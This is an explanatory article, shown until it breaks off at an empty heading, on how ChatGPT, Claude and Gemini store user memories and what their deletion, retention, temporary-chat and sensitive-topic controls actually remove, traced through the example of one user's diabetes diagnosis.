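# Memory controls and deletion in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

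## Where an assistant stores what a user tells it

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell AI assistants called ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each one answers requests using a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. At first, these assistants started each conversation without information from earlier ones. They now carry information about a user from one conversation to the next, which the companies call memory, and users can view, correct and delete it through settings. All three also offer a temporary chat (called an incognito chat in Claude), which stays out of both memory and the user's list of past conversations.

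Those settings are harder to explain than they look, because one remark can end up in about ten places and "delete" can mean anything from removing an entry from a menu to erasing a backup disk.

OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of ChatGPT users on 13 February 2024 and had opened it to free and paying users by 5 September, according to its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). At first, ChatGPT kept a list of short notes about the user. From 10 April 2025 it could also draw on all of a subscriber's past chats, and a lighter version reached free users that June. Gemini began to learn from past chats on 13 August 2025. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out 'Temporary Chat' and 'personal context'* explained that only subscribers had anything similar before then, and they had to ask for an earlier conversation. Anthropic brought memory to Claude's Team and Enterprise plans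 on 11 September 2025, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic lets Claude remember previous interactions to streamline work* (2025) reported, and extended it to individual subscribers on 23 October, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025). OpenAI then rebuilt ChatGPT's memory in June 2026.

### How stored text reaches the model

A language model retains nothing from a conversation once it has produced its reply. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request to the model as "independent and stateless". Even within a single chat, the model therefore has to receive all the earlier messages again with each new one. OpenAI's servers can resend them automatically, but developers still pay for the old text each time.

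A model permanently holds its weights, the numbers set in training that determine what it does. Chatting does not change them. The survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) sorts the memory of language models into three kinds: information encoded in the weights during training, information in the current input, and information kept in an external store for later use. A commercial assistant's memory feature is the third kind. It consists of ordinary stored text and software that selects which parts to include in the model's input.

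Suppose that on 3 March 2026 a user asks an assistant for a week of dinners and mentions in passing that her doctor has just diagnosed type 2 diabetes. Six months later she opens a new chat and asks about a birthday cake. The input that the model receives might look like this (the example is invented, and real inputs are much longer):

```
General instructions: Give helpful answers. Today is 9 September 2026.

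Notes about the user:
- Lives in Leeds and cooks for two.
- Has type 2 diabetes.

From a chat on 3 March 2026:
The user wanted a week of dinners after a diabetes diagnosis.

New message: What could I bake for a birthday on Saturday?
```

She typed only the last line. The product added the rest, so the word "diabetes" now appears twice in the model's input, and the model will probably suggest something low in sugar. If the product had left out both the note and the excerpt from March, the model would have had no reason to avoid suggesting an ordinary sponge cake. If it had left out only the note, the excerpt would have had much the same effect. A user who deletes the note and then gets a sugar-free recipe may well conclude that the deletion failed, even though the note is gone and only the excerpt remains.

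ChatGPT's first memory feature worked much like the notes in this example. One day after OpenAI announced the test, the developer Simon Willison (2024) published the instructions that ChatGPT received about a tool named "bio". The model could send a sentence to the tool, the product saved it, and the sentence appeared in the input of later conversations under the heading "model set context". *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a May 2025 post on the security blog Embrace The Red, described the same arrangement, but each note now had a timestamp. These notes are saved memories, which are short, separate texts about the user that the assistant keeps for later chats.

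Past chats need a different method because they usually contain too much text to fit in the model's context window, which limits how much text it can handle in one request, including its reply. OpenAI's documentation gives the limit for one older model, GPT-4o, as 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which several years of daily conversation could easily exceed. A larger window would hold more, but *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, points out that it still provides no storage between sessions and no means of deletion; the software around the model has to provide both.

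One solution is to search old transcripts for passages relevant to the new question and paste the best matches into the input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and Claude uses it to search past chats, according to Anthropic's 2026 help page *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The other solution is to condense the transcripts in advance. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company's account of its June 2026 system, describes a background process that reviews many conversations, identifies what matters about the user and keeps the result up to date. If a user has mentioned a July trip to Singapore, the process later changes the entry to record that the trip has happened. The user can read a memory summary, a description of the user that the system writes and keeps current.

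The difference between these methods matters for deletion. A search result is a piece of the original chat, so it should disappear when the chat and its index entry are deleted. The sentence about Singapore is new text that the user never wrote, and it may draw on several chats. Deleting one of those chats does not by itself determine what should happen to the sentence.

### Where the diagnosis can end up

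The sections on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use the woman with the March diagnosis as their running example. She mentioned the diagnosis once in a chat and now wants what she said deleted. Information from her message may be stored in one or more of the following places, depending on the product, her account type and her settings.

| Place | What it might hold |
|---|---|
| Transcript in the chat history | Her message word for word, and the assistant's reply |
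| Saved memory | "Has type 2 diabetes" |
| Memory summary | A clause in a longer portrait, such as "plans low-sugar meals since a diagnosis in March" |
| Search index over old chats | Keywords or numerical codes that let a search find the March chat |
| Uploaded files | The clinic's letter, if she attached it |
| Connected apps | A clinic appointment in her calendar or an email from the doctor |
| Safety and debugging logs | A copy of the exchange, with the time and technical details |
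| Samples for human review | A copy for staff or contractors to read and rate, perhaps without her name |
| Training datasets | The chat as one example among a great many |
| Model weights | No readable sentence, at most a slight effect on the numbers |

To build a search index, many systems turn each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. A search for "blood sugar" can then find a passage that only contains the word "diabetes". People can't read an embedding, but it is derived from what the user wrote, so it needs to be deleted too.

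Connected apps are services such as Gmail that the assistant may read for information about the user. The diagnosis may have been in her email before she mentioned it in a chat, and she can clear every note and transcript in the assistant without deleting the doctor's email. If the assistant keeps its access to the mailbox, it could pick up the diagnosis again. Similarly, if she deletes the note but keeps the March chat, a background process that rereads old chats could write the note again. Whether this can happen depends on the product.

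Computer scientists who study AI agents have started to treat deletion as a cascade, which should start at the source and follow every copy and derivative. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of systems with lasting memory, lists raw logs, summaries, embeddings and cached inputs among the places where a single fact may already be stored when a user asks a system to forget it. Ding and colleagues regard a deletion that doesn't reach all the copies and derivatives as only an edit to what the system retrieves. To follow the derivatives, the system needs a record of which text came from which, and summarising tends to destroy that record. Once a program has merged forty chats into a paragraph, it may have no record that the clause about low-sugar meals came from a chat on 3 March.

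Ding and colleagues also read the public documentation of several deployed assistants, including ChatGPT. Users could inspect and delete some memories, but the documentation rarely showed how derived memories came about. The survey did not test the products themselves, so a company might track where derived memories come from without disclosing it. The research literature is not very reassuring either, since 269 of the 435 works in the survey's collection dealt with retrieving stored information and only 66 with forgetting it. The collection is incomplete, but a fuller count would probably still show more work on retrieval.

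### What "delete" can mean

In its weakest sense, deleting something means hiding it from view. The March chat disappears from the sidebar, and the user can no longer open it. Database engineers call this logical deletion. Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* that a deleted record drops out of query results at once, but its bytes can stay on the disk until a clean-up process removes them.

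A company can also stop using the information. The text still exists, but the product no longer puts it into the model's input, so the assistant recommends ordinary cake again. Some users want only that. It is easy to mistake for deletion, because an assistant that has lost a fact behaves the same way as one that no longer receives it. Some experimental systems "forget" by ranking old notes progressively lower in their searches. Ding and colleagues object that such a note is still there and that the right query will bring it back.

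The company may instead keep the text but detach it from the account. Google, for example, keeps search queries for a set period after disconnecting them from users' accounts, according to its general retention policy, an undated page about its services as a whole. A related step, de-identification, removes names and other identifying details from a record and keeps the rest. How much protection this gives depends on what the rest contains. "I have just found out I'm diabetic" could come from millions of people. But if the same chat mentions that its author is the only vet in a particular village, removing her name does little to hide her identity.

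More often, pressing "delete" schedules the data for removal. The deletion window is the time between the user's deletion and the provider's removal of the data from its systems. Under Google's policy, the company aims to remove the item from view immediately, and from then on may no longer use it to personalise its services. Erasing it from the storage systems generally takes around two months, which often includes up to a month in which Google can recover the item. Encrypted backups can hold the data for up to six months. There are sensible reasons for these delays, since people delete things by mistake and servers fail.

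Most people who press the delete button probably expect it to erase their data from all systems. That would have to include the transcript, the notes, the provider's logs and any copies set aside for human review or training. A legal hold, a duty to keep data that may be evidence, can override the normal deletion schedule.

Even after a record is completely erased, someone may still be able to infer the fact it held. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a small employee table from which one person's pay band has been deleted. The table still shows that this person has the same team, job title and level as two coworkers, whose pay band is visible. The researchers therefore judge a deletion by how much the remaining data, and any traces of the deletion itself, change an observer's belief about the missing value. A good deletion keeps that change small, though the observer may still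 have good grounds for a guess from what he knew beforehand.

By that standard, the woman in the example must delete more than the sentence containing "diabetes". Suppose the assistant also has a note that she counts carbohydrates and an old chat in which she asked whether to take her metformin, a common drug for type 2 diabetes, with food. A person or model given those two items can infer the diagnosis. If she deletes items one at a time, she has to think of the related ones herself.

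What she needs to do depends on what bothers her. If she is tired of sugar-free recipes, the product only needs to stop using the information. If she shares a laptop, hiding the chat may be enough, provided the notes are removed too. If she worries about hackers or a stranger at the company reading her chat, she needs the data erased, and it matters how long that takes.

Finally, the company may have already trained a model on her chat. The model's weights don't hold information about her in a separate entry that an engineer could delete, so deleting every stored copy of the chat would leave the model unchanged. Removing the chat from the training dataset affects only models the company trains afterwards.

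## ChatGPT: saved memories, the memory summary and deleted chats

ChatGPT currently has two memory systems, and what users can see and delete depends on which one their account has. The older system, which OpenAI now calls legacy saved memories, keeps a list of separate notes. The newer one, improved memory, uses a background process to read past chats and keep a description of the user up to date. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States began to receive it on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI planned to bring it to free users and other countries over the following weeks. It is off by default in workspaces for regulated data, such as those of hospitals.

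Where OpenAI offers the choice, users can switch between the two systems under Settings > Personalization > Memory. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, revised in late October 2026, states that users keep their chats when they switch, but it does not explain what happens to the notes or the summary in the system they leave.

### What the user can see

The legacy list is easier to check because the user can read and delete each saved memory. Some plans also let her search the list, sort it or look at earlier versions. But the older settings also include Reference chat history, which lets ChatGPT use information from past chats that was never saved as a memory. This information has no storage limit of its own and changes over time. OpenAI's help pages don't mention a list where the user can read it, although she can ask ChatGPT what it remembers.

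With improved memory, the user reads a memory summary. The sample OpenAI published in June covers someone's work, hobbies, travel interests and community involvement. The company acknowledges that the summary is incomplete and may leave out less relevant details, details unsuitable for a summary, and details from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually.

OpenAI doesn't define "unsuitable". A medical condition might well count, since few people want to see one in an overview of their hobbies. If it does, the woman with the diabetes diagnosis could find no mention of it in her summary and wrongly conclude that ChatGPT had no record of it.

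A second view, called Sources, may appear below a reply that used personal information. It can show a past chat, a saved memory, a file, an email from a connected app, or a custom instruction (a standing direction the user wrote). Depending on the item, the user can open it, correct it, delete it or mark it as not relevant. Sources is better than the summary for finding where a detail came from, because it leads to the item the user would have to delete.

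Sources is incomplete too. OpenAI warns that it may not show every factor that shaped a response. It also only shows information ChatGPT used, and ChatGPT doesn't search a user's history for every reply. If she asks about a birthday cake and gets an ordinary sponge recipe with no Sources below it, the diagnosis may still be stored.

### What each control does

Most of the controls affect only one of the places where information is stored. The table gives their effects as OpenAI described them in October and November 2026.

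| Control | What it does | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't mention this again" | Makes ChatGPT refer to the information less | The chat, file or email that the information came from |
| "Delete and turn off memory" | Clears what the summary displays and switches the feature off | All past chats |
| Deleting a saved memory | Stops ChatGPT from using that note in future | Every chat that mentions the same fact |
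| Turning off Reference saved memories | Stops the use of saved memories and also turns off Reference chat history | The saved memories themselves |
| Turning off Reference chat history | Schedules information remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and any saved memories |
| Deleting a chat | Removes the transcript and any connected-app data stored in it | A separate saved memory, and files saved outside the chat |
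| Archiving a chat | Takes it out of the sidebar | The whole chat, for as long as before |
| Disconnecting an app | Stops ChatGPT from reading the app in future | Chats that already used the app's data |

OpenAI promises only that the "Don't mention this again" option "reduces" future references, so ChatGPT may still mention the information. A user can get the same effect by telling ChatGPT in a chat not to use the information, but that request becomes part of her chat history and adds another record of the subject.

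OpenAI added "Delete and turn off memory" on 12 June 2026, eight days after the new system appeared. The help page limits the deletion to the information shown in the summary. The summary is incomplete, and OpenAI doesn't say what happens to remembered details that it never displayed. They may well be deleted too.

OpenAI tells users to delete unwanted items from the memory summary, but the only deletion button it lists for the summary clears everything. To remove one sentence, a user apparently has to highlight it and write a correction, or type the change into a text box. OpenAI doesn't explain whether a correction such as "remove my diagnosis" erases the remembered detail or only rewrites the summary.

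ChatGPT has kept saved memories separate from chats since the feature launched. In its 2024 launch announcement, OpenAI explained that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations" and that deleting a chat doesn't erase them, so users have to find and delete them separately. For the older system, OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* states that users must delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared the information to remove it fully.

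With improved memory, OpenAI tells users to check more places: the summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, files and connected apps. It says deletions and memory updates can take time to spread through the system, but not how long. Reference chat history is therefore unusual, because OpenAI gives a deadline for deleting the information ChatGPT derived from old conversations once a user turns the setting off.

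ChatGPT can save an uploaded document in a separate area called Library, or in its successor, Space. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* (November 2026 version) warns that deleting the chat doesn't delete that copy. If the woman attached a letter from her clinic in March, the letter may still be in Library after she deletes the chat.

When ChatGPT reads an email through a connected app to answer a question, some of the email's content can stay in the conversation. OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* explains that deleting the conversation removes this content, but disconnecting the app doesn't. To remove what ChatGPT took from her mailbox, a user therefore has to disconnect Gmail and also delete the chats that used it.

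### How a deleted memory can come back

The release note that introduced "Delete and turn off memory" warned that if users later turn memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in their history.

Suppose the woman selects this control and deletes nothing else. Her summary disappears and ChatGPT stops personalising its replies, but the March chat is still in her account. Three weeks later, tired of explaining that she cooks for two, she turns memory on again. The background process can now reread the March chat and may again record that she has diabetes, even though she hasn't typed the word since. If she had deleted the March chat and every other chat that mentions the diagnosis before turning memory on, the process would have had no transcript to get it from.

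It is less clear what happens if she leaves memory on and removes only the sentence about diabetes. ChatGPT could record that she removed the sentence and avoid writing it again, but OpenAI doesn't mention this. OpenAI also advises deleting the original chat, which suggests that she shouldn't count on such a record.

Legacy saved memories carry less of this risk. OpenAI explained in June that the original system wrote notes only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember that", so an old chat that nobody reopens shouldn't produce a new note. If Reference chat history is on, though, ChatGPT can still take the diagnosis directly from the chat, and the user will hardly notice the difference.

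### The 30-day window and its exceptions

ChatGPT keeps regular and archived chats in a personal account until the user deletes them.

When she deletes a chat, it disappears from her account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion from its systems within 30 days. Neither she nor OpenAI's support staff can restore the chat, even within those 30 days. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. The same 30-day limit applies to files in a deleted project or custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up for a particular purpose). The retention page gives no period for Library files in personal accounts.

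OpenAI makes two exceptions for chats. The first covers a chat that OpenAI has "already" de-identified and disassociated from the account. If OpenAI made such a copy in April, deleting the chat in December doesn't delete that copy. OpenAI sets no end date for these copies and doesn't tell users whether any exist for their chats.

The second exception covers chats that OpenAI must keep for security or legal obligations, and it also has no time limit. It was applied on a very large scale in 2025, when a court order suspended the 30-day schedule for chats that users had deleted.

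### Temporary and locked chats

A temporary chat avoids much of this work if the user chooses it before starting the conversation. It stays out of history and memory, and OpenAI doesn't use it to improve models while it remains temporary. Until the summer of 2026, it didn't use existing memories either. Since 27 August, users have had a choice between an unpersonalized temporary chat, which is the default, and a personalized one that can draw on memories, custom instructions and plugins (add-ons that connect ChatGPT to other services). They have to choose before the first message and can't change the setting afterwards.

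OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* stated in November 2026 that the company may still store these chats for safety reasons, but for no more than 30 days. Exceptions aside, the maximum is the same for a regular chat that the user deletes. The advantage of a temporary chat is that she has nothing to find and delete later. If she had asked for her week of dinners in one, there would be no saved memory, no sentence in the summary and no transcript for a background process to reread.

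Two actions weaken the protection of a temporary chat. The first is saving it, which turns it into a regular chat, even if it began without personalisation. ChatGPT may then use it for memory, and OpenAI may train on it if the user's model-improvement setting is on. The second is using a temporary chat with a custom GPT that sends data to another company. That company may keep the data for longer than 30 days under its own privacy policy.

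Locked chats, which OpenAI introduced on 20 October 2026, help people who share a laptop. A locked chat disappears from the regular history, the pinned chats and search, and opens only with a four-digit PIN or the phone's unlocking method. But according to OpenAI's *Using locked chats in ChatGPT*, locking doesn't create end-to-end encryption, shorten retention, change the model-improvement setting or remove what ChatGPT had already remembered. If the woman locks her March chat today, the note about diabetes stays in use, and a guest who asks for dessert ideas on her laptop might still learn of it.

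Locking a chat does stop messages the user sends while it is locked from personalising regular chats, although the locked chat can still use regular memory. In August, two months before the launch, Android Authority's *ChatGPT could soon let you lock chats behind a PIN or fingerprint* (2026) reported that, according to text in the Android app, such messages can personalise other locked chats. The released version probably works this way too, since OpenAI's help page refers to remembered information stored only within locked chats. If the user permanently unlocks the chat, regular memory may draw on the full conversation, including messages sent while it was locked.

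Resetting a forgotten PIN permanently deletes every locked chat, the remembered information stored only in those chats, and the files that only the old PIN protected. The reset is one of the few actions in ChatGPT that delete conversations and the memories drawn from them in a single step.

### Safety notes that continue with memory off

Even with memory off, OpenAI may make limited use of context from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. This also applies in temporary chats.

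To recognize risk across conversations, ChatGPT relies at least partly on what OpenAI calls safety summaries. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes these as short factual notes about earlier conversations, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. For example, a question about medicine doses may look harmless on its own but alarming if the user talked about wanting to die the day before. When OpenAI tested the approach across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, the score for safe responses rose by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

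There is a good reason to keep such a system outside the memory settings, since a person in crisis could otherwise switch it off, but this means users can't control the summaries as they can ordinary memories. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain errors. Neither the announcement nor the memory help page describes a way for users to read, correct or delete a summary. OpenAI says it keeps them "only for a limited time" but doesn't specify how long. It has also said it may explore similar methods for biological and cyber risks.

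The woman's request for dinner ideas after a diabetes diagnosis shouldn't lead to a safety summary, but it might if she had also written that she was thinking of harming herself with her medication.

### Removing the diagnosis, step by step

OpenAI lists the places a user has to clear but doesn't specify an order. It makes sense to remove the sources before the memories, because a background process can write a new memory from any source that remains. For the woman in the example, this takes seven steps.

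1. She opens a personalized temporary chat and asks what ChatGPT remembers about her health. This uses her existing memories without creating new ones.
2. She disconnects Gmail and her calendar, so that ChatGPT can't read the clinic's messages again.
3. She removes any mention of diabetes from her custom instructions.
4. She deletes the March chat and every other chat that mentions or implies the diagnosis, including archived chats, locked chats and chats in projects.
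5. She deletes the clinic's letter from Library or Space, and from any project or custom GPT to which she added it.
6. She deletes the saved memory "Has type 2 diabetes", along with the one about counting carbohydrates, and corrects the memory summary. If her settings include Reference chat history, she turns it off.
7. A few days later she reads the summary again and repeats her question from the first step.

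The fourth step probably takes the longest, because each time ChatGPT uses a memory in a reply, it may leave another copy of the fact in the chat history. In September, for example, she asked about a birthday cake without mentioning diabetes, but ChatGPT may have replied that it had chosen a low-sugar recipe because of her condition. That chat would then also contain the diagnosis.

She could replace most of the sixth step with "Delete and turn off memory". This is quicker and more thorough, but it deletes everything else in the summary, such as the fact that she lives in Leeds. If she has missed a chat, the diagnosis may return when she turns memory on again.

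A user in the United States may also have health data to clear. Since July 2026, eligible adults there have been able to connect medical records to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* describes a profile that lists current conditions, medications and family history. Users can mark a condition as no longer current, but this doesn't delete it. If they disconnect a medical provider, OpenAI deletes the data synced from that provider within 30 days. Details already in a chat stay until the user deletes that chat. ChatGPT doesn't create memories directly from the synced records, but it can create them from conversations about those records, so the diagnosis may still reach the memory summary.

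If the woman in Leeds completes the first six steps in one day (day 0), OpenAI's rules have the following results.

| What she wanted to remove | Day 1 | Day 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted chats | Gone from her account, but possibly still on OpenAI's systems | Gone, except for de-identified copies and anything OpenAI must keep for security or legal reasons |
| Deleted saved memories | No longer in use, though a log may exist | The log has passed its 30-day limit |
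| Information derived from old chats | May persist while the deletion takes effect | Gone if she turned off Reference chat history and left it off; otherwise OpenAI gives no deadline |
| The clinic's letter | Gone from Library or Space | Probably erased, but OpenAI gives no period for Library files in personal accounts |
| The temporary chat from the first step | OpenAI may hold a copy | Past its 30-day limit |
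| Emails and appointments | Still in her Google account, where ChatGPT can't read them | The same |
| A safety summary, if one exists | Still there | Unknown |

By then, these controls can't undo some uses of the diagnosis. If her model-improvement setting was on, OpenAI may have used the chats or the remembered information for training. ChatGPT may also have included a remembered detail in a web search; the help page gives the example of dietary preferences in a restaurant search. Deleting the memory won't retract a query that ChatGPT has already sent.

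OpenAI recommends requesting a data export from the Data controls menu to confirm which chats are still stored in an account. If the March chat is missing from the export, she knows it has left her account. For the logs and any de-identified copies, she has to rely on OpenAI's description of its systems.

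## Claude: memory entries that outlive the chats they came from

Until the summer of 2026, users could remove a remark from Claude's memory by deleting the chat that contained it. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), on 10 July the company replaced Claude's memory summary with separate saved memories, called entries, which stay in use after the user deletes the chat they came from. On 25 August, Anthropic added a list of topics where users can edit and delete what Claude has saved, and a setting for sensitive subjects such as health. By November, only a small number of Team and Enterprise organisations still had the older design.

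### Why deleting a chat used to be enough

In the older design, Claude summarised each of the user's chats and combined the summaries into one description of the user. It updated this description every 24 hours and used it in every new conversation outside a project. Each summary stayed linked to its chat, so when the user deleted a chat, Anthropic also deleted the summary and removed its content from the combined description within 24 hours. Ding and colleagues recommend roughly this kind of cascading deletion.

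Claude currently saves memory entries during a conversation. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, their next conversation starts with the new date. According to the help page of late November 2026, deleting a conversation doesn't remove the entries Claude generated from it. Entries also remain when a chat expires under a retention period, although some organisations' retention rules now cover memory too.

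Users could easily miss this rule. Anthropic's announcement of 25 August, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, describes how to edit and delete topics but doesn't mention what happens to them when a chat is deleted. In *Claudes Gedächtnis*, an article for a German trade site, Cornelißen (2026) found the rule only in the help centre and called it the one really surprising part of the change.

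Some older advice is now wrong, too. Syracuse University's undated guide for staff and students, *Claude has a memory. Here's how to use it*, recommends deleting a conversation afterwards to keep it out of memory. That worked when memory was a daily summary. The guide also suggests logging in to Claude through the browser's incognito mode, which is different from Claude's own incognito chat. A private browser window stops the browser from recording the visit, but Claude still saves an ordinary chat to the account.

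The old design had one large advantage for users who wanted Claude to forget something: they didn't have to know what it had remembered. Deleting a chat also removed its information from the summary. But users lost the transcript, and they had to find every chat that mentioned the fact. They could instead keep the chats and ask Claude to correct the summary. Anthropic doesn't explain whether such a correction survived later updates, which could draw on the same chats.

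A user can delete a memory entry and keep the chat it came from. The deleted fact is also less likely to come back than in ChatGPT, for two reasons. Claude saves entries during a conversation, and Anthropic promises that memory will start from scratch if a user resets it and later turns it back on.

The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* objected that saving during the chat removes the pause in which a user might decide that a conversation wasn't worth keeping. The objection has some merit, because under the old design a user who regretted a remark could keep it out of the description by deleting the chat before the next daily update. Now the entry may exist before she has finished typing. She can still delete it a minute later, so losing the pause seems less serious than having to delete the entry separately from the chat. Users who read their list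 of topics have finer control than before, but those who only delete chats are worse off and may not realise it.

### Reading, correcting and deleting entries

In November 2026, users could find the list under Settings > Your Claude by selecting "Manage" next to "Your memory", or under Settings > Memory in the older layout. Each topic is a short file that the user can open, change or delete. A change applies to every later conversation.

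A topic can hold more than one fact. Android Authority's *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time* (August 2026) pointed out that the "Delete" button removes an entire topic. To remove a single detail, a user has to ask Claude to take it out. Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*, from September, explains that the user presses the edit icon and describes the change in a text box. If a topic contains both "cooks for two" and "has type 2 diabetes", deleting it removes both facts, while an edit can keep the first.

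She can also tell Claude in an ordinary chat to forget something, and the update applies from her next conversation. As in ChatGPT, her request stays in the chat history until she deletes that chat.

A user who switches memory off can either pause or reset it. Pausing keeps all existing entries, but Claude stops using them and adds no new ones. If the user later resumes memory, Claude doesn't go back over conversations from the pause. Resetting permanently deletes every memory, including those in projects.

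According to the August version of the help page, users could delete individual memories "at any time", but according to the November version, they can do so only while memory is on. Someone who pauses memory because of one unwelcome entry therefore has to resume it to delete that entry, or reset everything.

The table gives the effect of each control as Anthropic described it in November 2026.

| Control | Effect on saved entries | Effect on old chats |
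|---|---|---|
| Deleting a chat | None | Removes that chat from the history |
| Deleting a topic | Removes everything in it | None |
| Telling Claude to forget a fact | Updates memory for the next conversation | None, and the request adds a new mention |
| Pausing memory | Keeps them but stops their use | None |
| Resetting memory | Deletes all of them, including project memory | None |
| Turning off sensitive topics | Removes the sensitive items | None |
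| Turning off chat search | None | Keeps them, but Claude can't search them |

### Projects and Cowork

A project in Claude is a workspace that groups chats and files on one subject. Each project has its own memory. At the end of August, Anthropic described this memory as separate from other projects and from chats outside projects. By late November, Claude was using a project's memory alongside the user's general memory and could also refer to new project memories in chats outside the project. A project's memory is still unavailable in other projects. To restore the full separation, the user must turn off "Use account memory" on the project's page.

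Suppose someone set up a project for health questions in September, relying on the separation. Unless she has changed this switch, something she tells Claude there today may influence a chat about holiday plans. Anthropic doesn't say whether the change also covers project memories that Claude saved earlier.

Deleting a project does delete its memory, according to the help page's passages on organisations' accounts. If personal accounts work the same way, deleting a project removes both the memory and its source, which deleting an ordinary chat no longer does.

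The general memory also extends to Cowork, the part of Claude that carries out longer tasks such as preparing a report or a budget. Chats and Cowork tasks that run in the cloud can each use what Claude learns in the other. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) noted in August that users couldn't turn memory off in Cowork while keeping it on in chat. Anthropic has since let users turn memory off for a single task, but they have to do so each time. Cowork sessions that run on the user's computer don't use memory.

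### Chat search reads the originals

Even if a user deletes every memory entry, Claude may still be able to search her old chats. A separate setting, "Search and reference chats", controls this. It is on by default for paying users and unavailable on free accounts. TechRepublic advises anyone who wants to limit what Claude can draw on to check both this setting and the memory setting.

Anthropic released chat search on 11 August 2025, a month before the first memory summaries. Willison (2025), in *Claude Memory*, reported Shlok Khemani's finding that Claude recalled earlier conversations by using two tools to search the raw transcripts, not summaries of them. A search can therefore bring back the user's own words, including details that Claude never saved to memory.

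The user can see when Claude searches past chats because the search appears as a separate step in the conversation. Claude's answer links to the chats it used, with an option to delete them. Claude can search all chats outside projects, but it can search a project's chats only from within that project.

Search could also undo the deletion of an entry. If Claude finds the deleted fact in an old chat and quotes it in a new chat with memory on, it might save the fact again as something that came up in the new chat. Anthropic doesn't address this case. Deleting the old chat or turning off search removes the risk.

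### Keeping a conversation out of memory

Users can keep a conversation out of memory in two ways, both of which they must choose before the first message. One is to turn off "Memory" in the "+" menu. Claude then neither uses nor adds to memory in that chat, and it doesn't search past chats from there. The chat stays in the history, however, and Claude can find it later from another conversation.

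An incognito chat stays out of the history and later searches. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* (November 2026 version) adds that Claude can still read the user's profile, including her personal preferences. If she has written "I'm diabetic, so keep recipes low in sugar" in her preferences, Claude will have that sentence in an incognito chat too. Users can't start an incognito chat inside a project, reopen it after closing it or turn it into a regular chat. The last restriction avoids a risk in ChatGPT, where saving a temporary chat makes it available to memory.

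### Sensitive topics

By default, Claude doesn't save anything to memory about the user's health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity or "other similar areas". To allow this, the user can turn on "Include sensitive topics in memory". Anthropic gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude could then take into account when it suggests recipes. The first time Claude declines to save something for this reason, it shows a notice that lets the user turn the setting on.

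When the setting is turned on, Claude doesn't go back to save what the user told it earlier. From then on, a notice appears above the message box each time Claude saves something sensitive. Old versions of the mobile app can't display the notice, so Claude doesn't save sensitive items there. If the user declines a notice or later turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive items it has already saved and keeps its other memories.

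David Gewirtz argued in ZDNET, according to The Next Web, that a warning at every save may not reassure someone who is struggling and wants help. A person who talks to Claude about her depression most evenings could see many of these warnings. But without them, she would have to keep checking the list to learn what Claude had recorded, and the interruption seems justified for information this sensitive.

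Claude keeps some information out of memory even if the user asks it to save it. The help page lists government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers and immigration status. The August announcement leaves out financial account numbers but adds anything that violates Anthropic's usage policy. Cornelißen, who spotted the difference, also pointed out that trade secrets appear on neither list, so Claude may well remember a client's contract terms.

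It is less clear how well Claude sorts borderline cases. "Has type 2 diabetes" is obviously about health, but "Likes recipes with the carbohydrates listed" could pass as a cooking preference even though it points to the same diagnosis. Anthropic says it applies safeguards and evaluations to memory, but its help page gives no figures for how often something sensitive gets past them.

Users in the United States can also let Claude read data from Apple Health, such as heart rate and blood pressure. Anthropic's *Use Claude with iOS apps* stated in May 2026 that memory "is designed to prevent" Claude from using sensitive health information in future conversations. Three months later, users gained the option to include health in memory, so the assurance may not hold for someone who has turned that setting on.

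### How long Anthropic keeps a deleted chat

When a user deletes a chat from a personal account, it leaves her history immediately, and Anthropic deletes it from its storage systems within 30 days, according to its page *How long do you store my data?* as of July 2026. The page gives no period for memory entries she deletes.

Several records last longer than an ordinary deleted chat. The table gives the retention period for incognito chats as of November 2026 and the others as of July.

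| Record | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Regular chat after deletion | Up to 30 days |
| Incognito chat | 30 days by default |
| Chat that automated systems flag as breaking the usage policy | Up to 2 years |
| Scores those systems give a flagged chat | Up to 7 years |
| Data associated with feedback, such as a thumbs-up | 5 years |

The two-year period depends on the automated flag, and Anthropic doesn't say that a person must confirm the violation first. A classification score contains much less information than a transcript, but it can still show, years later, that a system flagged someone's chat as a violation.

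The rule on feedback is more likely to affect ordinary users. If the woman in the running example pressed the thumbs-up button under her dinner plan in March, Anthropic keeps the data associated with that click for five years, about sixty times as long as it keeps a chat she deletes. That data may well include the exchange she rated.

Anthropic may also keep chats for as long as needed to comply with the law, resolve disputes or combat policy violations. It may keep anonymised or de-identified data longer for research and statistics. A separate retention period of up to five years applies to users who allow training on their chats.

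### The diagnosis with the setting off and on

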